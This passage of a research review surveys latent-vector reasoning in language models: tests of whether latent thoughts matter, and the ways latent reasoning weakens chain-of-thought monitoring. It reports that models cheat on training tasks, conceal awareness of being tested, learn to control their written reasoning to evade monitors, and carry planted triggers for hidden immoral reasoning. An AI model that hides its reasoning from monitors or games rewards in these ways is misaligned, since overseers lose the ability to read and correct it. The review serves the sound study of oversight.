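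Written chains have the advantage in approximate counting. To estimate how many settings satisfy a logical formula, a model using a written chain can draw settings at random, check each one and estimate the total from the share that succeed. Xu and Sato prove that deterministic latent thoughts cannot match this on some such problems, assuming that some counting problems have a fast randomised approximation but no fast deterministic one. The same holds for drawing fair samples from a large set of solutions. Their definition of latent reasoning allows randomness only in the output words, so it excludes methods that add noise to the vectors, such as GTS, or start from noise, such as Huginn.

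They tested the first result on looped transformers, which they found easier to train than Coconut. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Latent, 4 passes | Latent, 8 passes | Written, 8 steps | Written, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing group elements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
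| Edit distance between strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

The looped model needs far fewer steps than a written chain of thought, but each pass takes more arithmetic than a written step because it recomputes the whole sequence. With 64 steps, written chains do slightly better on two of the four tasks.

### Reading the vectors

Both sets of theorems describe what a network can do with suitable weights. To see what trained models do, researchers often use the logit lens, which applies the output matrix W to a hidden state from any layer:

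p^(ℓ) = softmax(W h^(ℓ))

Here h^(ℓ) is the hidden state at layer ℓ. The result shows which tokens the model would rank highest if its output were computed from that layer. The method suits small models such as GPT-2 because they use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, which makes latent thoughts directly comparable to token embeddings.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, applied it to GPT-2 models fine-tuned on ProsQA. In the model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next category was the most probable in the early steps, and the final answer became the most probable only at the end. In Coconut, the final answer was the most probable from the start. They infer that Coconut takes a shortcut, computing the answer in a single pass over the question and then copying it from one latent thought to the next.

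Even a pattern that looks like a search may not come from latent reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reproduced Hao and colleagues' breadth-first pattern in Coconut, but found it equally in a model with learned pause tokens in place of the vectors. That model had the same staged training but no way to feed one thought into the next. When the researchers kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, the pattern reversed. They ran a similar check on CODI, whose vectors often decode to the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem. The pause-token model's vectors did so even more often, although the model was less accurate. In every model, the match between each of the first three vectors and its corresponding written step weakened quickly after the first.

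#### Mixtures of tokens

Soft Thinking builds its superpositions directly by averaging token embeddings. At every 50th step of QwQ-32B's solutions, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran the model once with the averaged embedding and once with only its most probable token. The resulting hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

The mixtures had little superposition to begin with. Their average entropy was only 0.18, about the same as a mixture of 96 per cent one token and 4 per cent another. The more even mixtures tended to combine punctuation marks or prepositions, not different approaches to a problem.

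They therefore also gave Pythia-1B, a small language model, equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy of its predictions fell sharply in the last layers, but stayed high in a copy with random weights. The fall developed gradually during pretraining, which suggests that learning to predict the next token trains a model to commit to a single token. But random tokens are not competing solutions, so a model might still be able to keep two meaningful alternatives open.

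### Removing the vectors

A more direct test is to delete the latent thoughts and see whether the model still finds the answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did this on ProsQA, and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* did it on ProsQA and GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Source | Model | Task | With vectors | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2, Coconut | ProsQA | 99.0 | 99.0 |
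| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2, 135 million, Coconut | ProsQA | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion, Coconut | ProsQA | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Two layers, trained from scratch | simplified ProsQA | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| *Observable Patterns* | GPT-2, Coconut | ProsQA | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| *Observable Patterns* | GPT-2, Coconut | GSM8K | 35.7 | 7.7 |
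| *Observable Patterns* | GPT-2, CODI | GSM8K | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| *Observable Patterns* | GPT-2, pause tokens | GSM8K | 26.4 | 21.4 |

The fine-tuned models lost at most one point on ProsQA, the task where Coconut had its clearest advantage over written chains. That advantage must come mostly from the training. GPT-2 scored 76.7 per cent on ProsQA in Hao and colleagues' experiments when trained to answer directly, whereas models trained with the Coconut curriculum score about 98 per cent with the vectors removed. Gradually replacing written steps with vectors seems to teach the network to follow the links in a single pass.

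The large drops need careful interpretation, because removing a model's usual vectors also gives it an unfamiliar input. Guessing between the two destinations would score 50 per cent, so the two-layer model, at 13.8 per cent, often failed to give a sensible answer. With three random seeds, the same design averaged 30.9 per cent without vectors. On GSM8K, Coconut's 7.7 per cent without vectors is below the 16.5 per cent that Hao and colleagues got from a model trained to answer directly. With its vectors, Coconut still scores about 19 points higher than that model.

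#### Moving the vectors to another problem

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* also used causal tracing, which leaves every position in place. The researchers ran a model on one question, then on a second question with a different answer, and copied some of the hidden states from the first run into the second. If the output moved towards the first answer, the copied states must have carried information about that answer.

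On ProsQA, copying the latent thoughts had almost no effect, while copying the states of the question restored most of the original output. On GSM8K, copying all the latent thoughts together brought Coconut and CODI closest to the original output, even though the models were still reading the wrong question. The GSM8K result is the best evidence that latent thoughts can carry information about a particular problem and that the answer depends on it.

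Latent thoughts can influence a model's answers without improving them. On GSM8K, the version of Coconut with mixed training stages also responded strongly to copied thoughts, but removing its latent thoughts raised its accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 per cent. Without them, it may have gone back to writing out its steps, because its training sometimes included earlier stages. A model with written chains of thought scored 41.9 per cent.

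### Perturbed vectors and planted shortcuts

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared Coconut's latent thoughts with written reasoning in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One experiment swapped the reasoning between questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The swap lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 per cent with written reasoning, but left it almost unchanged with five latent thoughts (60.9 to 61.0 per cent). Across the four models, the swap changed 53 to 75 per cent of the answers with written reasoning and 8 to 23 per cent with latent thoughts.

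They also trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from the model's hidden states. They then shifted the states just far enough for the classifier to stop recognising the request as harmful, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model's reply changed as intended. In Llama 3, shifting the written reasoning worked 50 per cent of the time, and shifting the vectors 5 per cent. In Qwen2.5, the rates were much closer, at 11.9 and 9.6 per cent.

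These tests favour written reasoning in some ways. The models learned to use latent thoughts on logic puzzles, so their vectors may never have held anything useful about general knowledge or harmful requests. A written explanation can also name an answer, which a model can easily copy even when the explanation comes from the wrong question.

Two further experiments planted shortcuts in Coconut's training data. When C was the correct option for 75 per cent of the MMLU training questions, about 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with 30 per cent after balanced training. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the researchers added passages that hinted at the answer. The trained model scored nearly 100 per cent when the hint pointed to the right answer, 13 per cent when there was no hint, and almost zero when the hint pointed to a wrong answer.

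Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning encourages shortcuts. They note that the model began to follow wrong hints almost every time in the second round of training, when vectors first replaced written steps. But the second round also gave the model more practice on the same biased data. Training a model with written chains on that data would show whether the vectors caused the change.

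### Silent thoughts in a chess model

*The Weight of Silence* (July 2026) ran the same tests on a model before and after reinforcement learning. The model, based on Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, reads a chess position, produces four latent thought vectors, writes part of an explanation and chooses a move. The study replaced the four vectors in several ways and measured the percentage of chosen moves that were legal.

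| Replacement for the vectors | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average thought for every board | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Positions removed | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The model did about as well with random vectors in place of its thoughts, so it evidently doesn't need to read anything about the board from them. Reinforcement learning improved the moves without changing this. The thoughts were also nearly the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. That figure alone would be weak evidence, since vectors that are mostly the same can still differ in a small but important way. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But if the model relied on such small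 differences, random vectors would have made its moves worse.

According to the study, the results suggest that latent training improves the model's weights and that the model doesn't use the vectors as a scratchpad. Chess was a limited test of that idea. The model found the best move only about 10 per cent of the time, which the study says is close to the rate for random legal moves, so there may have been little reasoning for the vectors to hold. The model also still wrote three of the five sections of its explanation in words. All the results come from one training run.

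Tests on Switch, a mathematics model, showed a similar pattern, but its developers drew the opposite conclusion. *The Weight of Silence* reports that they took problems Switch had solved using latent steps and changed those steps. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 33.3 per cent when zeros replaced the steps, to 81.0 per cent when the model skipped them, and to 90.5 per cent when random vectors of the same length replaced them. The developers concluded that the latent steps do necessary work. However, the test included only problems the model had already solved, so changing the steps could not have raised the score. In both models, zeros did far more damage than random vectors, so a large drop in accuracy after zeroing is weak evidence that the original contents mattered.

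### Interventions on single steps

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent thought at a time to zero and let the model recompute the later ones. They tested Coconut and CODI with three base models. On GSM8K, zeroing a thought changed 10 to 20 per cent or more of answers in several models, while on CommonsenseQA it mostly changed fewer than 10 per cent. The effect was often largest for thoughts in the middle of the trajectory, and smaller in stronger models. Given what zeros did to the chess model, some of these changes may come from the unfamiliar input. But the difference between the two benchmarks fits the finding that arithmetic answers depend more on the vectors.

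They also measured how a change at one step affected the answer the model would give at each later step. In written reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step, but in latent reasoning it often affected a much later step more than the next one. In Coconut, the effect often went straight from an early thought to the last. The vectors therefore don't behave like a written solution in which each line builds on the one before.

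On StrategyQA, Li and colleagues looked for superposition in questions that the model answered "yes" on some runs and "no" on others. Their score at step t was

SS(t) = min(p_yes(t), p_no(t))

If the two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.4, and if they have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.05. The score was low from the first step with the model's normal answer format. When the same hidden states were read with a different prompt, it was much higher and dropped only at the last step. The vectors may therefore still contain information about both answers after the model's output favours one, or the second prompt may produce less confident predictions.

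### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the models were trained. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch, whose vectors gave substantial probability to several possible next categories. These models had no pretraining on text, but they also solved a simpler version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, and their training never included a complete written solution. Teaching them written chains first did not remove the superposition.

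Width also mattered. With about 15 million parameters, a model with two layers and vectors of 768 numbers scored 96.0 per cent, whereas one with 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers scored 72.4 per cent. Removing the second model's vectors lowered its score by only 2.4 points. This fits the theory, in which a thought needs enough dimensions to keep many points separate.

The task also matters, because ProsQA offers two answers and a network with enough layers can apparently find the right one without any intermediate steps. A small synthetic test like this may therefore invite shortcuts that harder problems would not allow. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues doubt, however, that larger models or harder tests would produce superposition by themselves, and point out that Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require exploring several paths. They suggest that the real advantage of vectors may be that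 they can represent intermediate results that don't correspond to words.

*Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* described stages in Coconut, a fine-tuned model, that look more like a search than a shortcut, and replacing an early thought delayed the right answer. A model can have more than one way to reach an answer, so it may use its latent thoughts when they are present even if it can answer without them, and removing them shows only whether it needs them.

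### Consequences for search

If the answer doesn't depend on the latent trajectory z, then

p(y | x, z) = p(y | x)

for every z, and any score computed from the answer has a slope of zero. An energy function that reads the vectors can still have a slope, so a search could keep lowering the energy without changing a single answer.

If answers depend only weakly on the latent vectors, changing the vectors once can't improve accuracy much, because accuracy can't rise by more than the share of answers that change. When Zhang and colleagues swapped latent thoughts in Llama 2, 7.8 per cent of the answers changed, so accuracy could have risen by at most 7.8 percentage points. A search can change the vectors many times, but if the output responds to the disturbance and not to what the vectors contain, the search is in effect sampling new answers and relying on the scorer to choose among them. In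 GradCuit, taking random steps and checking the answer gave nearly half of the gain over fixed vectors.

Some methods are better suited to search. Coconut and CODI on GSM8K pass the copying test, so better vectors could lead to better answers in those cases. PLaT and LatentSeek turn their vectors directly into text. In an artificial task, editing MarCos's random vector changed its solutions as intended.

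Vectors can also improve an answer without containing any of the reasoning. TASCO uses the same vectors for every question, so they can't hold the steps of any particular solution, yet it did better than LTPO. Its vectors must help by changing how the model writes solutions in general. LTPO's vectors may do the same. Researchers could check by giving each question the vectors optimised for a different question.

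## Monitoring reasoning that is not written down

When a model's answers depend on its latent thoughts, as Coconut's and CODI's appear to on arithmetic, the vectors contain reasoning that nobody can read directly. Developers look for bad behaviour partly by reading written chains of thought, so replacing text with vectors gives them less to check, and accuracy scores do not measure this loss.

### What a reader can check

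A reader of a written solution to the pens problem can find an error and see what kind it is. "3 × 14 = 45" is an arithmetic slip, while "14 − 9 = 5" comes from misreading the question. If the model reasons in vectors and writes only "33", the reader can check the answer but not the method. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates two qualities that a chain needs: legibility, meaning that a person can follow it, and coverage, meaning that it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A latent trajectory could contain every step and still be illegible.

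For safety, a model's intentions matter more than its arithmetic. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious reasoning. The software can then block the action, or a person can review it. Models that cheat on their training tasks often write that they are doing so, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) says that reading chains could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

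Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a written chain of thought can work. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The stronger reason is that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, because only written tokens carry an ordinary transformer's results back to its first layer. Latent thoughts remove that necessity. A 100-layer model that takes ten latent thoughts first runs through 11 × 100 = 1,100 layers before it writes a word.

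### Text as an imperfect record

The position paper treats a written chain as an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. A chain can look harmless while the harmful reasoning happens inside the network, and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. Training can also make chains less informative. Heavy reinforcement learning may push their wording away from ordinary English, and rewarding chains for their style or content may make them less faithful to how the model reached its decision.

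Later tests found that models left some reasoning out of their text and had growing control over what they wrote. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool for turning a model's activations, the numbers inside the network, into text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one module describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and also learned a secret it could use to blackmail him. It refused to do so, and its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test, but the tool's descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found this kind of awareness more than 5 per cent of the time, while the rate in the written reasoning was mostly near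 zero. However, the tool is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and a description could help with that and still be partly wrong.

OpenAI earlier found that frontier models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about their own chains of thought, and took this as good news because such models might also be bad at hiding their reasoning. Newer models are much better at following these instructions. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed them 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, only calls to software tools.

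OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often overall. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. Base models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architectural changes also increase this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), draganover urged all frontier laboratories to publish how the ability to solve problems without written reasoning rises with the ability to predict text.

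Written reasoning is still less opaque than latent vectors. A model that writes out its reasoning has to omit or disguise something to mislead a reader, whereas a latent trajectory is unreadable even if nothing in training favours concealment.

### What a search does to the steps

Optimisation can make the steps even less meaningful. Suppose the last step in a latent solution to the pens problem subtracts one number from another. 42 minus 9 is 33, but so is 50 minus 17. A search that scores only the answer gives both pairs the same score, so it can end with numbers that correspond to nothing in the question.

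With LatentSeek, Llama 3.1's solutions to GSM8K problems often had non-words such as "thecy" and "theella" in their first three tokens. One problem asks how far each of two trains travels in two days. The ordinary written chain of thought wrongly gave 197.5 miles. After LatentSeek's search, the solution contained phrases such as "down step two andLet" but reached the right answer, 230. Li and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning for a language model need not resemble human reasoning.

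The garbled words may not have carried any reasoning, though. LatentSeek edits each token without accounting for its neighbours, so the edits alone can garble a sentence, and they affect only the opening. Another solution, about software downloads, begins with "the total downloads of downloads" and then gives a readable sum, 60 + 180 + 126 = 366. The strange opening may only have made the model abandon its first approach. Incoherent text is still a problem for oversight. Li and colleagues warn that it can make their reward unreliable, and a monitor reading it would face the same difficulty.

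GradCuit's solutions read normally but don't show the optimised vectors behind them, so fluent text does not necessarily reveal more about the reasoning. During the search, GradCuit and LatentSeek write drafts that a monitor could read, whereas LTPO writes none.

A developer could add readability to the score, for instance by penalising vectors that a step decoder cannot turn into sensible text. The decoder's output would then be another proxy, and it could fail as in PLaT, where the written steps need not match the plan. Penalising whatever a monitor flags has a similar weakness, because the search would favour vectors that pass the monitor, whether or not the reasoning had improved.

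### Probing for planted intentions

Latent reward models can often predict from the vectors whether an answer will be right. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) tests whether a classifier can also detect harmful reasoning when the output looks harmless. The experiment uses 12,000 short social scenarios, each with one moral and one immoral five-step chain, written by GPT-4o. Ramjee trained GPT-2 on 10,000 of them with Coconut's curriculum, replacing each written step with two latent thoughts.

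The special token T is meant to start immoral reasoning, and a second special token, O, lets that reasoning affect the output. The last column gives the percentage of moral outputs on 1,000 new scenarios with six latent thoughts.

| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Output in training | Share of training data (per cent) | Moral outputs in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | moral | moral | 40 | 94.2 |
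| T | immoral | moral | 20 | 91.7 |
| O | moral | moral | 20 | 93.8 |
| T and O | immoral | immoral | 20 | 12.4 |

Ramjee then trained a linear probe for each latent thought, which estimates

p(immoral reasoning | z_t) = σ(w_t · z_t + b_t)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probes learned to tell prompts with both tokens from prompts with O alone, where the outputs differ. The real test was to tell prompts with T alone from prompts with neither token, where the outputs look the same. Accuracy was 89.4 per cent at the first latent thought and fell steadily to 58.3 per cent at the sixth, with 50 per cent being chance. Ramjee's interpretation is that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it, so monitors should concentrate on the early thoughts.

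A simpler explanation is that the probes could be detecting traces of T itself, since T is present on one side of both comparisons and absent from the other. Those traces might also fade as the trajectory goes on. Testing whether the probes also react to a third token that has no effect on behaviour would help to separate the two explanations.

It is also unclear whether T alone produces immoral reasoning. Ramjee counts a trajectory as misaligned if adding O to the prompt would make the output immoral. But the prompt comes before the latent thoughts, so adding O can change them, and the model might reason immorally only when it sees both tokens. Adding O after the last latent thought would be a stricter test. The study also covers only one small model with a planted behaviour, so it does not show how well probes would detect bad intentions that arose in ordinary training.

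Even if the 89.4 per cent figure is real, the probe would raise many false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 led to harmful reasoning and the probe had the same error rate on harmful and harmless cases, it would raise about 118 false alarms for every true one. Probes are more useful as a first filter, which is how OpenAI uses them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool use. If the reasoning were entirely latent, those models could examine only the actions and outputs.

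### Building latent steps from separate features

A probe finds a pattern that goes with some behaviour, but does not show that the pattern causes it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, designed a latent reasoning model, LSTR, in which researchers can remove parts of a step and see what happens. It computes each latent thought as

z_(t+1) = A h_t + D s_t + b

The matrix A gives a direct linear path from the hidden state h_t. The list s_t has 16 times as many entries as h_t. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and the model sets all but the 128 largest to zero. Each remaining feature adds its own column of the matrix D to the next thought. This part of the model is a sparse transcoder, which interpretability researchers usually fit to a model that has already been trained, but here it produces the thoughts.

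With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, LSTR scored 40.2 per cent on GSM8K, and CoLaR, a similar method without sparse features, scored 40.1 per cent. Written chains of thought scored 49.4 per cent. The researchers then removed a few of LSTR's features at every step, and likewise individual dimensions of CoLaR's vectors. The figures for these removals are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Removed per step | LSTR, most active | LSTR, random active | CoLaR, largest | CoLaR, random |
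|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| 3 | −11.8 | −0.7 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| 5 | −15.1 | −2.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| 10 | −16.5 | −0.7 | −3.0 | +2.0 |

The most active features clearly affect the answer. But switching off the entire sparse path caused a loss of only 5 points, compared with 16.5 points for removing ten features. If both tests used the same model, part of the larger loss may come from an unbalanced vector that the network cannot use, as with the zeroed thoughts in the chess model, rather than from losing the information in those features.

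The direct path is a bigger obstacle to monitoring. It reached 35.2 per cent alone, while the sparse features without it reached 0.3 per cent, so a monitor that read only the features would miss much of what the model uses. The features also lack reliable meanings. Wang and colleagues label them with the most similar token embeddings, call this a weak probe, and leave systematic labelling to later work.

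### Reading unspoken words

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) starts from meanings instead. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Unlike the logit lens, it allows for differences in how layers represent words, by first translating the hidden state with a matrix

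J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

which records how a small change at layer ℓ and position t affects the last layer at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The readout is softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), where norm rescales the vector.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" component for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

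The lens has also been useful in safety audits. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding components could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

The method captures only part of the computation. Its basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and the components it finds account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. Those components affect answers more than their size suggests. In a related test on 90 questions, swapping the readable part of an intermediate concept changed the answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder. However, routine processing often does not depend on the readable part. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part, the model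 named a French author when asked for one who wrote in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in Spanish.

These experiments used ordinary language models, which predict a next word at every step. Coconut's latent thoughts instead produce further vectors before any text, and an optimised vector may lie far from the states used to compute J_ℓ. A lens for models that reason in latent vectors would therefore need its own swap tests.

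### What is public about frontier models

As of early December 2026, no developer has publicly said that a frontier model reasons mainly in latent vectors. The closest known case is GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly repeats some of its layers, as Huginn does. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes this claim to a report in *The Information* based on an anonymous source. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that people cannot read. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news about Astra, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

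OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he did not deny that the model uses recurrence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, the defence is that running layers twice adds about as much unwritten computation as building a deeper network, and Astra still has to write a token after each pass. Coconut has no such limit, because it feeds whole thoughts back without writing them down. OpenAI has not published the number of layers in either Astra or GPT-4, so outsiders cannot check Pachocki's comparison.

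Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had raised concerns about monitorability, including Korbak and Balesni, the position paper's first two authors. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute the company's account.

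The position paper had suggested that developers who deploy a model without a readable chain of thought should explain why in its system card, the safety document published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer. The card's training section does not describe Astra's architecture.
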